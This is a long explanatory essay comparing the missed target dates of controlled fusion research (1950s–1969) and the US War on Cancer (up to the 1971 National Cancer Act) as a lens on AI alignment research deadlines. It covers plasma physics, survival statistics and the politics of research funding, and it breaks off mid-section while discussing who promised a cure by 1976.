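# Fusion energy and the War on Cancer: research missions that missed their dates, and what they suggest for AI alignment deadlines

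## What the two programs aimed at, and how a research date can be missed

A mission program is research that governments or private investors organize around one practical goal, often with a target date. Controlled fusion and the War on Cancer are two of the longest-running examples. Fusion research began in the early 1950s and aims to build power plants that run on the kind of reaction that heats the sun. The War on Cancer is the popular name for the enlarged US research effort that followed the National Cancer Act, which President Richard Nixon signed in December 1971. Both had public money and political urgency, and supporters of both named dates that passed decades ago without the promised result. Both have still made progress. In 2022 a fusion experiment released more energy than its lasers had delivered to the fuel target. The US cancer death rate was still falling in 2023, and *Cancer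 statistics, 2026* (2026), the American Cancer Society's annual tally, estimates that 4.8 million deaths have been averted since 1991.

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Since 2023, some AI companies have set dates for parts of this work, because the methods are of little use if they arrive after the systems that need them. People planning around these dates want to know how much money and urgency can speed up work on a problem whose difficulty nobody has measured. Fusion and cancer research are useful comparisons because both have gone on long enough for the dates promised early on to pass. The comparison is limited, since alignment researchers have no agreed measurement comparable to the energy output of a fusion machine.

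### Fusion: what has to happen, and what gain counts

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. The easiest reaction uses deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which combine into a helium nucleus and a neutron. The products weigh slightly less than the ingredients, and the missing mass turns into energy.

Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide fast enough to overcome the repulsion. In practice, this requires heating the fuel to about ten times the temperature of the sun's core, according to the National Academies' *Controlled Nuclear Fusion*, a survey chapter from around 1980. Far below that temperature, electrons separate from their nuclei and the gas becomes a plasma, which conducts electricity and responds to magnetic fields. Contact with a solid wall would cool and contaminate the plasma, so magnetic machines hold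 a very low-density plasma away from the walls for seconds at a time. The leading type is the tokamak, a ring-shaped machine whose magnetic fields come partly from a current in the plasma itself. Laser machines instead crush a fuel pellet about a millimeter across, and the fuel has to burn within about a billionth of a second, before it flies apart.

In 1955 the British physicist John Lawson worked out how good the confinement has to be. In *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, Wurzel and Hsu (2021) rederive his result from an energy budget. Only about a fifth of the energy from each deuterium-tritium reaction goes to the helium nucleus, which can stay in the plasma and heat it. The neutron carries the rest out of the plasma. That fifth has to replace the energy the plasma loses through radiation and heat leakage.

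Write *n* for the density of the plasma, *T* for its temperature and *τ* for the energy confinement time, which is how long the plasma would take to leak an amount of heat equal to everything it holds. Fusion heating and radiation both grow with the square of the density. Call them *n²h* and *n²r*, where *h* and *r* depend only on temperature. The plasma holds heat of 3*nT* and leaks it at a rate of 3*nT/τ*. It keeps itself hot when

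*n²h* ≥ *n²r* + 3*nT/τ*, or, rearranged, *nτ* ≥ 3*T* / (*h* − *r*).

This is the Lawson criterion for ignition, the state in which a plasma needs no outside heating. Below about 4.3 kiloelectronvolts (keV, the unit physicists use for plasma temperature), or roughly 50 million degrees Celsius, *r* is larger than *h*, and the plasma can't ignite at any density or confinement time. Above that temperature, density and confinement time can substitute for each other, so a plasma half as dense has to hold its heat twice as long.

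Researchers often multiply density, temperature and confinement time to get the triple product, *nTτ*. In an idealized uniform plasma, ignition takes a triple product of at least 2.9 × 10²¹ keV-seconds per cubic meter, at a temperature of about 14 keV. With 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic meter, hundreds of thousands of times thinner than air, the plasma must be confined for about two seconds. The triple product is useful for charting decades of progress, but it can overstate the performance of a machine that runs too cold. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) gives the example of a shot at Sandia National Laboratories whose triple product passed 10²¹. On a chart, that shot is level with a magnetic machine that gets back as much energy as it takes in, but its fuel was at 2.6 keV, far too cold to do that.

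Gain, written Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to heat the fuel. In a record shot on April 7, 2025, the National Ignition Facility in California, the world's most energetic laser, delivered 2.08 megajoules of light to a target and released 8.6 megajoules, for a gain of 4.13, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026). This gain counts only the energy in the laser light, but the lasers draw about 300 megajoules of electricity for each two-megajoule shot, according to the American Institute of Physics' *National Ignition Facility Achieves Long-Sought Fusion Goal* (2022). The record shot therefore released less than 3% as much energy as the lasers drew, in the form of heat and fast particles that a power plant would still have to turn into electricity.

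A power plant has to power its own heating system before it can sell any electricity. Suppose, using typical values from Wurzel and Hsu, that a magnetic plant turns 40% of its heat into electricity and that 70% of the electricity used for heating reaches the plasma. The plant then generates 0.28 × (Q + 1) units of electricity for each unit it uses for heating. At Q = 1 it recovers 56% of the electricity it uses, and it breaks even only at a Q of about 2.6. Lasers turn perhaps 10% of their electricity into light, which raises the break-even Q to 24. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a plant worth building needs a Q of about 20 with magnets and about 100 with lasers.

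Even a high Q would leave most of the engineering to do. *Fusion Ignition and the Path to Inertial Fusion Energy* (Osolin 2024) lists ten shots a second and nearly a million precisely made targets a day among the requirements for a laser plant. At the time of the 2022 result, Livermore's director, Kim Budil, was still asking whether the facility could manage more than one shot a day. Tritium barely exists in nature, and half of any stock decays in about 12 years, so a plant has to breed its own from lithium around the reaction chamber. The chamber also has to survive years of neutron bombardment. The National Academies chapter distinguished three kinds of feasibility. Scientific feasibility means achieving laboratory conditions that would give net output in a reactor, technological feasibility means having a device that delivers usable net energy more or less continuously, and commercial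 feasibility means having one that customers would want at the price. A demonstration plant, the first fusion plant to deliver net electricity in a form that engineers can scale up, falls between technological and commercial feasibility. A date for "fusion" means little unless it specifies which of these it refers to.

### Cancer: cure, survival and the death rate

Cancer is more than a hundred diseases, so it is a mistake to set a single date for "the cure" as if it were one. In all of them, cells multiply when they should not because they have accumulated mutations in the genes that control growth and repair. People inherit a few of these mutations, but most arise during life from tobacco smoke, sunlight, some viruses or copying errors when cells divide. Because the damage builds up over time, most cancers become more common with age. Tumors differ in their mutations, even between two patients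 with cancer of the same organ, so a drug that works on one may do nothing for another. As a result, survival varies widely. The American Cancer Society (2026) puts US five-year survival at 62% for myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, 28% for lung cancer and 22% for liver cancer.

People usually call a cancer patient cured when the cancer has gone and will not return. Statisticians cannot observe that directly, so they count how many patients are still alive after a fixed time. Five-year relative survival is the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis, divided by the share of similar people without the disease who are alive after the same five years. If 60% of patients and 75% of the comparison group are alive, relative survival is 60/75, or 80%. The division removes the effect of heart attacks, accidents and other causes of death that people with and without cancer share.

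Surviving five years after diagnosis still doesn't mean a patient is cured. The National Cancer Institute, the US government's main cancer research agency, points out that some five-year survivors still have cancer and that in others it will return. Survival rates can also rise without anyone living longer, if tumors are found earlier. A patient whose tumor will kill them at 70 regardless of treatment counts as a five-year survivor if a scan finds it at 63, but not if doctors find it at 67.

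The death rate avoids that problem because it does not depend on when a cancer is diagnosed. It also reflects prevention. Someone who avoids lung cancer by never smoking lowers the death rate but does not appear in survival figures. The National Cancer Institute's *Director's Message* calls mortality trends "the best indicators of progress against cancer". They are the nearest thing the field has to a ground-truth measure, because they track progress toward the real goal regardless of what researchers believe about their own work. However, the death rate could fall a long way without any new cures, and a cure for a rare cancer would hardly change it.

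The cancer death rate needs to be corrected for age. Older people die of cancer far more often than younger ones, so an aging country's crude rate (deaths divided by population) can rise while the risk at every age falls. The numbers below describe an invented country where this happens, with death rates given per 100,000 people.

| | Share under 65 | Death rate under 65 | Share 65 and over | Death rate 65 and over | Crude rate | Age-adjusted rate |
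|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 90% | 50 | 10% | 1,000 | 145 | 145 |
| Year 2 | 80% | 45 | 20% | 900 | 216 | 130.5 |

Between the two years, the risk of dying of cancer falls by a tenth in both age groups. But the crude rate rises by almost half, from 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 145 to 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 900 = 216, only because a larger share of people are old. A statistician calculates the age-adjusted rate for year 2 by applying that year's death rates to the age structure of year 1. This gives 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 900 = 130.5, exactly a tenth lower than the year 1 rate. US agencies do the same calculation with narrower age groups. The CDC, the federal public health agency, weights its rates by the US population of 2000, usually in 19 age bands.

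### Four kinds of dated statement

A missed date means something different depending on whether the date was a hope, a goal or a prediction. People who argue about missed dates often treat the three as the same.

The hope of a cure for cancer by 1976 was a campaign slogan. The year was the 200th anniversary of American independence, and nobody had derived it from the biology. Missing such a date therefore reveals little about the science. It shows how campaigners raised support, and it can make people trust researchers less, including those who never made the promise.

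In 2022 the US Department of Energy was targeting both a pilot fusion plant and commercial deployment in the 2030s, the American Institute of Physics reported. Managers set targets partly to concentrate effort, and a program that hits every target has probably set them too low. A missed target is hard to interpret on its own, because the problem may have been harder or the effort smaller than expected, or the target may have been a stretch from the start.

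Other schedules hold only if stated resources and results arrive. The US fusion plan of 1976, for example, gave different completion dates for different budgets. Missing a date in such a plan shows that the planners misjudged the work if the money came, but leaves the plan untested if it didn't. Supporters of a program have an interest in blaming a lack of money, which is a good reason to look up the actual budgets.

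Among the kinds of missed date, a missed forecast counts most directly against the forecaster's understanding. The National Academies chapter expected fusion to pass the test of scientific feasibility "with luck, by the early to middle 1980s". No experiment released more fusion energy than it received until December 2022, although the chapter's test, suitable conditions in the laboratory, was somewhat looser. One such miss may be bad luck, which the wording allowed for, but a run of misses in the same direction is harder to excuse. The chapter also correctly said that fusion could not have a substantial effect on electricity supply before 2020, though an earliest possible date is much easier to get right than a likely one.

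Real statements mix these kinds. After the 2022 shot, Budil guessed that "with concerted effort of investment" a few decades of research could put scientists in a position to build a laser fusion plant. The forecast depends on that investment, and anyone who repeats the number of decades without the condition turns the forecast into a promise.

It can also be unclear what counts as reaching the goal. Omar Hurricane, a physicist at Livermore, has warned that people confuse "ignition" with "gain". A shot in August 2021 met the physicists' criterion for ignition, in which the fuel's self-heating exceeds its energy losses. The official US definition required more fusion energy than laser energy, and the laboratory took another 16 months to meet it. Whether ignition was achieved by the end of 2021 therefore depends on which definition is used.

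Forecasts often miss because they rest on a wrong estimate of what the task requires. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), Budil recalled that John Nuckolls, who proposed laser fusion at Livermore in the 1960s, thought that about 1,000 joules of laser energy would be enough. The shot that worked used two million. Nuckolls had a pencil and a one-dimensional computer model, and the laboratory learned how much his calculations had left out by building a series of larger lasers.

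## Fusion, 1951 to 1969: early forecasts and plasmas that escaped

The physicists who began magnetic fusion research in the early 1950s also underestimated the task. They expected to reach fusion temperatures with a large enough effort, but spent most of two decades finding out why the plasma kept escaping.

In March 1951 President Juan Perón of Argentina announced that Ronald Richter, a physicist working in a secret laboratory, had released fusion energy under control. The claim was worthless, but it prompted serious work elsewhere. On a ski trip, the Princeton astronomer Lyman Spitzer thought about how magnetic fields might hold a plasma, and by May 11 he was presenting a design to the US Atomic Energy Commission (Stix 1998, *Highlights in Early Stellarator Research at Princeton*). The commission gave him $50,000 for the first year (Hammett 2024, *Spitzer Fusion Innovation*). In Moscow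 the news sped up a plan that Andrei Sakharov and Igor Tamm had drawn up the previous autumn, after a letter from a Red Army sergeant gave Sakharov the idea. Stalin approved the program on May 5. Britain had started earlier, on a smaller scale. George Thomson of Imperial College London was sketching a ring-shaped reactor by early 1946 (Hendry and Lawson 1993, *Fusion Research in the UK 1945–1960*).

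All three countries kept the work secret, partly because a fusion reactor's neutrons could make explosives for bombs. Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov (2001), in *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion*, think this was the deciding reason in Moscow. Sakharov calculated that his reactor could breed up to 100 grams of tritium a day, or 80 times that mass of uranium-233. For a while, even top-secret Soviet reports used the code words "goo" for plasma and "altitude" for temperature.

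### The bomb, the atomic pile and the forecasts of 1955

The United States exploded its first thermonuclear device in late 1952. At Princeton, a group under John Wheeler had been helping to design the bomb while another under Spitzer tried to control fusion. Wheeler's group closed soon after the test, and Spitzer's is now the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Princeton and Fusion Energy*. Success with bombs made physicists confident that a reactor would follow about as quickly, according to Shafranov, who joined the Soviet program in 1952.

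Building a hydrogen bomb and building a fusion reactor have less in common than they seem to. In a bomb, a fission explosion heats and compresses the fuel until it is dense enough to burn before it flies apart, so nothing has to hold it in place. A magnetic reactor has no such explosion and must hold a very thin gas in place for seconds. Bomb designers had learned how fast hot nuclei fuse, but they had not needed to learn how a plasma moves in a magnetic field.

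Fission power was the other misleading precedent. In August 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha presided over a UN conference on atomic energy in Geneva. He reminded his audience that Enrico Fermi had run the first fission reactor less than fifteen years earlier, then forecast that someone would find a way to release fusion energy under control "within the next two decades" (speech reprinted in IAEA, 2008). Some scientists at the conference thought Bhabha highly optimistic, but he insisted that he was being conservative, according to Time's *The Atomic Future*. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission and knew about its secret fusion work, would say only that fusion was a long-range project.

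Bhabha plainly had power stations in mind, since he said that when the method arrived, the world's energy problem would "truly have been solved forever". Shafranov later argued, generously, that the forecast came true in a certain sense, because Soviet researchers were holding a hot plasma well before 1975. ITER's *When fusion was almost there* reports that Amasa Bishop, who directed the US program, also thought it reasonable to hope for a full-scale power-producing device "within the next decade or two", though he asked for "a sprinkling of good luck". When reporters at the next Geneva conference asked Bhabha how long was left, he subtracted the time that had passed and replied "Twenty minus two", according to Modern Power Systems.

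### Pinches, and why they kink

The simplest way to hold a plasma is to pass a large electric current through it. The current heats the plasma and creates a magnetic field around it, which squeezes it into a thin column away from the walls. Physicists call this a pinch. In theory the temperature rises with the square of the current, so doubling the current should make the plasma four times as hot. Soviet experimenters thought the pinch would lead to a fast solution and put their main effort into it.

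Pinches fail in two ways, which physicists named the sausage and kink instabilities. If the column narrows slightly at one point, the magnetic field at its surface strengthens there and narrows it further, until it looks like a string of sausages and breaks. If the column bends slightly, the field lines crowd together on the inside of the bend and spread out on the outside, so the extra pressure on the inside bends it more. In both cases a tiny flaw grows, and the column tends to hit the wall within millionths of a second.

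A second magnetic field, running along the column, can stiffen it. In 1952 Shafranov worked out how strong this field must be. Write *B*₁ for the field along the column, *B*₂ for the field that the current creates around it, *a* for the column's radius and *λ* for the length of the longest bend that fits. The column is stable when

*B*₁ / *B*₂ > *λ* / 2π*a*.

In a ring of radius *R*, the longest bend is the whole circumference, 2π*R*, so the condition becomes *aB*₁ / *RB*₂ > 1. Physicists now call the left-hand side *q*, the number of times a field line travels the long way around the ring for each time it winds around the short way.

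A larger current raises *B*₂, so the condition also limits the current, which made it unwelcome. Shafranov's colleagues believed that fusion would need at least 2 million amperes and liked to run their machines at 200,000 or more. Under their conditions, the formula allowed less than 50,000. Mirnov (2016), in *V. D. Shafranov and Tokamaks*, describes how Shafranov and a friend reduced the current in a pinch to 50,000 amperes and saw the signs of instability disappear. Lev Artsimovich, who headed the Soviet program, asked them who needed such a thing. They never published the result, and the TMP, a 1955 forerunner of the tokamak, kept running at currents far above the limit. Its ceramic walls also contaminated the plasma. For years, Soviet plasmas stayed at 10 to 30 electronvolts (eV), roughly 100,000 to 350,000 degrees Celsius, which was hundreds of times too cold for fusion.

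### ZETA's neutrons

In January 1958 British physicists seemed to have made a breakthrough. ZETA, a large pinch machine at the Harwell atomic laboratory, had a ring-shaped aluminum chamber with a bore of about a meter. According to Time's *Toward H-Power*, a stabilizing field kept the pinch off the walls for up to 5 milliseconds, about a thousand times as long as in a much smaller American machine, and the deuterium reached 5 million degrees. The machine also produced neutrons, as expected when deuterium nuclei fuse. Thonemann, Butt and colleagues' *Controlled release of thermonuclear energy* (1958) appeared in *Nature* alongside American results.

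John Cockcroft, Harwell's director, told reporters he was "90% certain" that at least some of the neutrons came from a thermonuclear reaction. Peter Thonemann, who led the experiment, would not commit himself. One newspaper headline the next morning read "A Sun of our own!", according to ITER's *Sixty years ago*. Asked when fusion power would follow, Cockcroft said it would take at least ten years and might take 50, and that "twenty plus" was the most reasonable guess. His forecast was careful for its time, but even the 50 years had passed by 2008 without a fusion power station.

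Counting neutrons could not show whether the reaction was thermonuclear. In a thermonuclear plasma, all the fuel is hot and the nuclei fuse in random collisions. In an unstable pinch, sudden changes in the current create strong electric fields that accelerate a few nuclei to high speed. These sometimes fuse with slower nuclei they hit, while most of the gas stays far too cold to fuse. This can't lead to a power plant, because two nuclei that approach each other are about a thousand times more likely to scatter than to fuse, as Dean explains in *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research* (2002). The fast nuclei therefore lose nearly all their energy without fusing. Within months the British authorities announced that at least 95% of ZETA's neutrons were not thermonuclear.

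Soviet physicists had been through the same episode in secret. On July 4, 1952, their counters picked up neutrons from a deuterium pinch, and the excitement ended only when Artsimovich demanded thorough checks. But secrecy doesn't fully excuse the British mistake. Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project, had lectured on the Soviet pinch work at Harwell in April 1956, and an American had presented work on neutrons from pinches at an open conference in Venice in June 1957. Time's report on ZETA warned about "false neutrons". Sebastian Pease, who co-wrote the ZETA paper, later said in his foreword to Hendry and Lawson that the excitement of the research "overrode the judgement of the commanders".

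### Stellarators and Bohm diffusion

Spitzer wanted a machine that could run continuously, without a large current in the plasma. A simple ring of magnets can't hold such a plasma, because the field is stronger near the hole of the ring than at its outer edge, which makes nuclei drift one way and electrons the other. The separated charges create an electric field that pushes the plasma into the wall. Spitzer's design, which he called a stellarator, twisted the ring into a figure eight so that the drift in one bend would cancel the drift in the other. In January 1952 he also described a plain ring with a current in the plasma, in effect the tokamak, but dismissed it because the current could not be steady and would probably stir up the plasma.

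Confinement looked easy in theory. A charged particle circles a magnetic field line and moves sideways only when it collides with something, by about a centimeter at most each time. In a paper of July 23, 1951, Spitzer calculated that a deuterium-tritium plasma would produce 37,000 watts of fusion power per centimeter of length and lose only 530 watts through this slow leakage.

Eight days later he wrote a second paper that cast doubt on the first. It cited the physicist David Bohm, who had studied electric arcs in magnetic fields and found that plasma leaked across the field much faster than collisions could explain. Waves and turbulence in the plasma were carrying it outward. In Bohm's formula, the time a plasma takes to leak out of a tube is roughly

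*τ* ≈ 2.7 *Ba*² / *T*,

with the time in seconds, the magnetic field *B* in tesla, the radius *a* in meters and the temperature *T* in eV. Collisions become rarer as a plasma gets hotter, so ordinary leakage should slow down. Bohm diffusion speeds up. It also improves only in proportion to the magnetic field, where ordinary leakage improves with its square.

The stellarators lost plasma at least as fast as Bohm's formula predicted. The B-3 machine, which started up in 1958, had a tube with a radius of 2.5 centimeters and a field of up to 4 tesla. At 100 eV the formula gives a confinement time of about 70 microseconds. Stix reports that B-3 lost plasma about three times faster than the Bohm rate and never held it for more than a few tens of microseconds. Model C, a 12-meter racetrack that ran from 1961 to 1969, also followed Bohm's formula. By 1958 the program had grown well beyond Spitzer's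 first $50,000. That year Robert Ellis, a physicist on the project, described it in *Lyman Spitzer Jr. \*38's Stellarator* as a $34 million effort.

Sakharov had planned a reactor with a plasma 2 meters in radius in a field of 5 tesla. At 14 keV, the best temperature for ignition, such a plasma would have a confinement time of about 4 milliseconds by Bohm's formula. It needs around two seconds at the usual density, so it would leak some 500 times too fast. Many physicists came to fear that Bohm diffusion was a law of nature, which would make reactors of any reasonable size impossible.

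### Geneva and the lean decade

By 1956 Kurchatov had concluded that fusion needed international cooperation, and his Harwell lecture was the first step toward it. Britain and the United States declassified all their fusion research at the second Geneva conference in September 1958. Scientists presented more than 100 fusion papers there, and the Americans exhibited four real machines. Delegates found that the rival programs had tried similar approaches and met the same instabilities, which none of them had solved.

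The forecasts became more cautious. Thonemann thought it would take ten years to find out whether fusion could generate electricity and then, if so, another ten to find out whether it was worth doing. Edward Teller, the American bomb designer, said he did not believe that "in this century it will be a thing of practical importance". He expected neutrons to damage the reactor's materials and make the energy too expensive. An IAEA official wrote in an internal memo that month that industrial fusion was very far off, that none of the existing approaches might work, and that specialists already knew this.

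Dean (2004) writes in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* that the US effort "struggled during the 1960s". Soviet physicists remember years of deep pessimism. Artsimovich told a conference in Salzburg in 1961 that fusion would certainly come, "only we do not know how long we shall have to remain in Purgatory".

Physicists did come to understand plasmas better during the decade. At Salzburg, Mikhail Ioffe reported that he had stabilized a plasma in an open-ended magnetic bottle by shaping the field so that it grew stronger in every direction away from the plasma. Theorists worked out which waves make a plasma turbulent, and experiments with cooler plasmas gradually reached confinement times five to ten times longer than Bohm's formula predicted. Optimistic forecasts returned before anyone had achieved this in a hot plasma. The February 17, 1968 issue of Science News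 carried the heading "Power within 30 years," which the magazine reprinted in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*.

### T-3

After Geneva, Kurchatov was so impressed by the stellarator that he pressed his engineers to stop building T-3, the large tokamak that later ended the pessimism. Shafranov and a colleague argued that a tokamak could hold a fatter plasma than a stellarator of the same length and heat it with a larger current, and the project survived. By this time, tokamak builders were keeping the plasma current within the limit they had once ignored.

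In 1965 Artsimovich told a conference at Culham, Britain's new fusion laboratory, that tokamaks were confining plasma for longer than Bohm's formula predicted. Mirnov, who worked on T-3, remembers the claim as three times longer, while Shafranov gives the figure as almost ten times. The other attendees didn't accept it. In August 1968, in Novosibirsk, the Soviet team reported electron temperatures approaching 1 keV, over 10 million degrees, and confinement about 30 times better than the formula predicted.

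Many Western physicists still doubted the temperatures, which the team had measured indirectly, so Artsimovich invited a group from Culham to bring its own instruments to Moscow. The British physicists brought five tons of equipment for Thomson scattering, a method they had developed in which they fired a laser through the plasma and collected the little light that bounced off electrons. Electrons moving toward the detector shift the light to shorter wavelengths and those moving away shift it to longer ones, so the spread of wavelengths shows how fast the electrons are moving, and therefore how hot they are, at a chosen point. The group's paper, *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969), reported temperatures from 100 eV up to 1 keV, which agreed with the Soviet measurements wherever the two could be compared.

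In an interview with Tuck and Lubkin, *Artsimovich Talks About Controlled-Fusion Research* (1969), Artsimovich suggested that the Americans wait a year or two to be sure of the results before building their own tokamaks. Princeton instead converted Model C into a tokamak within six months and soon confirmed the improvement.

T-3 was still far from a reactor. Wurzel and Hsu list a temperature of only 0.3 keV for its ions, the particles that have to fuse, and an energy confinement time of 3 milliseconds. (Artsimovich quoted 20 milliseconds, apparently for a different measure.) T-3's triple product was about 145,000 times too small for ignition. But Bohm diffusion no longer looked like a law of nature.

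### Could anyone have estimated the work?

Fusion scientists often explain the early missed dates by saying that they had to create the science of plasma physics before anyone could tell how much work lay ahead. The best evidence for this comes from T-3. To decide how large a reactor must be, and so what it might cost, a designer needs to know how confinement changes with a machine's size, current and magnetic field. Mirnov and a colleague set out to measure this in 1967 and found that confinement improved with the plasma current and density but did not depend on the strength of the main magnetic field. Both the collision theory and Bohm's formula predicted that it would, and some physicists accused Mirnov of incompetence. His formula later predicted the performance of the next tokamaks almost perfectly, and it closely resembles the one that the designers of ITER, the international reactor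 experiment, used thirty years later. Anyone forecasting a date for fusion power in 1955 lacked this relationship, the most important input to the calculation, and the theories available would have given a wrong one.

However, some of the leading researchers knew that the science was missing. Spitzer wrote in 1951 that with a plasma like his "almost any type of behavior would not be too surprising". Three years later, he and engineers from General Electric and Westinghouse designed a 165-meter power plant with 20,000 tons of magnet coils by assuming that confinement would be adequate. Teller said at Geneva that physicists were "not even clever enough, I believe, to recognise the surprise if it came along". Nobody could have named the right date without the missing science, but that doesn't explain why people named dates anyway.

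Eduard Hintz, a German physicist who attended the 1958 conference, gave part of the answer in an interview for the IAEA booklet. He said reporters would not accept that scientists didn't know, so the scientists said "20 years or more", which was further ahead than anyone could foresee. He thought that giving numbers at all might have been a mistake. John Lawson, who derived the Lawson criterion, said in 2005 that he had known he would not live to see fusion power. Lawson was speaking with hindsight, but Strauss, Teller and the IAEA official made their cautious statements in the 1950s.

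Teller's forecast, also a lower limit, has held up best. He was worried about radiation damage and cost, which would have delayed power stations even if the plasma had stayed confined. Limited knowledge of plasma physics therefore explains only part of the error in the optimistic forecasts. That explanation also stops applying from 1969, when planners had a working tokamak and measurements from which to estimate the size of the next one.

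## Cancer, 1955 to 1978: the virus program, the 1971 Act and the hope of a cure by 1976

While fusion researchers were struggling to confine their plasmas, cancer researchers had better grounds for optimism, because some of their patients were recovering. Until the 1940s doctors treated cancer only with surgery and radiation, which cannot reach every cancer cell once the disease has spread. Leukemia, a cancer of the blood-forming tissue, has usually spread by the time of diagnosis. In 1948 Sidney Farber, a physician at Children's Hospital in Boston, published evidence that the drug aminopterin could make acute leukemia in children disappear temporarily. Before such drugs, half the children with the disease died within four months. Rettig reports in *Cancer Crusade* (1977), a history of the National Cancer Act, that by the early 1970s median survival in many clinics had reached three years,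 and some children had lived more than five years with no sign of leukemia.

### Testing drugs on mice

In April 1953 Farber showed a Senate subcommittee a slide of a boy who was still alive 45 months after his treatment began. The senators thought the government could look for cancer drugs the way it had developed penicillin and antimalarial drugs during the Second World War. In April 1955 the National Cancer Institute set up the Cancer Chemotherapy National Service Center to test chemicals on a large scale. Annual spending on the chemotherapy program rose from $5 million in fiscal 1956 to $43.7 million in fiscal 1962.

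The center's staff collected compounds and tried each one on tumors transplanted into mice. If a compound acted against a tumor, they checked how poisonous it was to animals. Doctors then gave the promising ones to patients, first to find a tolerable dose and then to see whether they worked. All of this could be done without knowing what causes cancer. But the method depended on mouse tumors responding to drugs as human tumors did, and nobody knew how often that happened. The center started with three mouse tumors. In 1960 its chief, Stuart Sessoms, told the institute's advisers that it was "fantastic to expect" three tumors to predict results for dozens or hundreds of human diseases, and the center added more.

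The budget grew faster than the staff could use it well. In December 1957 Kenneth Endicott, the center's first chief, asked for it to level off while the staff worked out the problems, but Congress raised it again within months. One veteran of the program told Rettig that it had involved "a lot of 'first look' at materials and little follow-up", which he blamed on the program accelerating too rapidly. The program produced drugs that worked against fast-growing cancers such as leukemias and lymphomas, but it had far less success with slow-growing solid tumors, which make up most cases.

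### Viruses that cause cancer in animals

Viruses seemed to offer a way to prevent cancer. In 1911 Peyton Rous ground up a chicken tumor, filtered out the cells and injected the remaining fluid into healthy chickens, which then developed tumors. A virus small enough to pass through the filter was transmitting the disease. Few researchers took much interest until 1953, when others confirmed that Ludwik Gross had transmitted leukemia between mice in the same way. Within a few years researchers had found several more leukemia viruses in mice and a virus that caused 23 types of tumor in hamsters.

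If viruses also caused human cancers, a vaccine might prevent them, as Jonas Salk's vaccine had begun to prevent polio in 1955. In 1958 Congress gave the National Cancer Institute an extra $1 million to look into this. Carl Baker, who helped plan the work and later directed the institute, writes in *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs* that the aim was to find out whether viruses caused any human tumors and, if so, whether vaccines could stop them. He knew the program well but was not a neutral observer.

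### Mary Lasker's campaign

Mary Lasker, a New York philanthropist and the widow of an advertising executive, had lobbied for medical research since the 1940s. In 1959 she told a television audience that Americans spent less on cancer research than on chewing gum. By 1968 the growth in federal research budgets had slowed, and her main allies in Congress had died or were retiring. That year the physician Solomon Garb argued in *Cure for Cancer: A National Goal* that researchers already had enough scientific leads and that the country should pursue them as it had pursued spaceflight. Lasker gave copies to her friends. In 1969 she, Garb, Farber and others formed the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer.

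On December 9, 1969, the committee ran a full-page advertisement, *Mr. Nixon: You Can Cure Cancer* (1969), in the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. Lasker's lobbyist Luke Quinn wrote the text. He quoted Farber, who said "We are so close to a cure for cancer" and argued that the country lacked only the will, money and planning that had put a man on the Moon. As encouragement, Quinn added that drugs could already cure 4 of about 200 types of cancer, which was only 2% of them.

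Lasker then persuaded Ralph Yarborough, a Texas Democrat who chaired the Senate's health committee, to set up a panel of consultants in the spring of 1970. She and her allies chose most of the members. Half were doctors and scientists, and the others included several prominent Republican businessmen, whose support would make it harder for the Nixon administration to object. Benno Schmidt, a New York investor, chaired the panel.

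The panel reported on December 4, 1970. It recommended a national plan and a new cancer agency, independent of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research organization that included the National Cancer Institute. It also recommended raising the cancer budget from $230 million in fiscal 1971 to between $800 million and $1 billion in fiscal 1976. Rettig writes that the panel arrived at these sums by "choosing the appropriate set of round numbers". The members argued much longer about whether the agency should be independent of the NIH. In September only five of them supported the idea, but Schmidt and Lasker had persuaded the rest by early October.

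Nixon took up the cause in his State of the Union address of January 22, 1971. He asked Congress for an extra $100 million and called for the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon" (National Cancer Institute, *National Cancer Act of 1971*). Three days later, Senator Edward Kennedy, whom many people expected to run against Nixon in 1972, introduced a bill based on the panel's report. The historian Robin Wolfe Scheffler, interviewed for KFF Health News's *The War on Cancer at 50* (2021), thinks Nixon wanted to take the issue away from his rivals.

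### What the Act changed

The leaders of the NIH and most medical scientists opposed an independent cancer agency. Philip Lee, chancellor of the University of California, San Francisco, warned that it would compete with other fields for money and talent, according to Time's *The Politics of Cancer*. The public supported it. In April 1971 Lasker's friend Ann Landers asked the readers of her advice column to contact Congress, and about a quarter of a million did, according to Retro Report's *The War on Cancer*. The Senate passed its bill by 79 votes to 1. The House insisted on keeping the institute inside the NIH, and Nixon signed the compromise on December 23, 1971.

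The Act authorized about $1.6 billion over three years. The institute's budget rose from $181 million in 1970 to $589 million in fiscal 1974, which included money from the previous year that the courts had forced the administration to release. The panel's proposal would have provided $600 million to $700 million that year. For 1975 the institute asked for $750 million and the White House offered $600 million. Funding ran somewhat behind the campaigners' plan, but it had more than tripled in four years, so a shortage of money can't explain much of what followed.

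The Act also gave the institute more independence. Its director could now send a full budget request to the president. Jonathan Rhoads, the surgeon who chaired the institute's new advisory board, recalled that earlier requests had passed through four or five levels of officials, any of whom could cut them. His account appears in *The Impact of the National Cancer Act* (1991), a collection of statements by people who had run or promoted the program. A three-member panel, with Schmidt as its first chairman, reported directly to the president. Rhoads's board could advise on the institute's contracts and its own laboratories as well as on grants. The number of comprehensive cancer centers was to rise from three to at least 15.

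### Who promised a cure by 1976?

Later accounts disagree about who made the promise. History News Network's *The "War on Cancer" at 50* (2021) attributes it to Nixon, without citing a speech. The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective* attributes it to the Act's most optimistic boosters. The documents of the time support The Cancer Letter's account.

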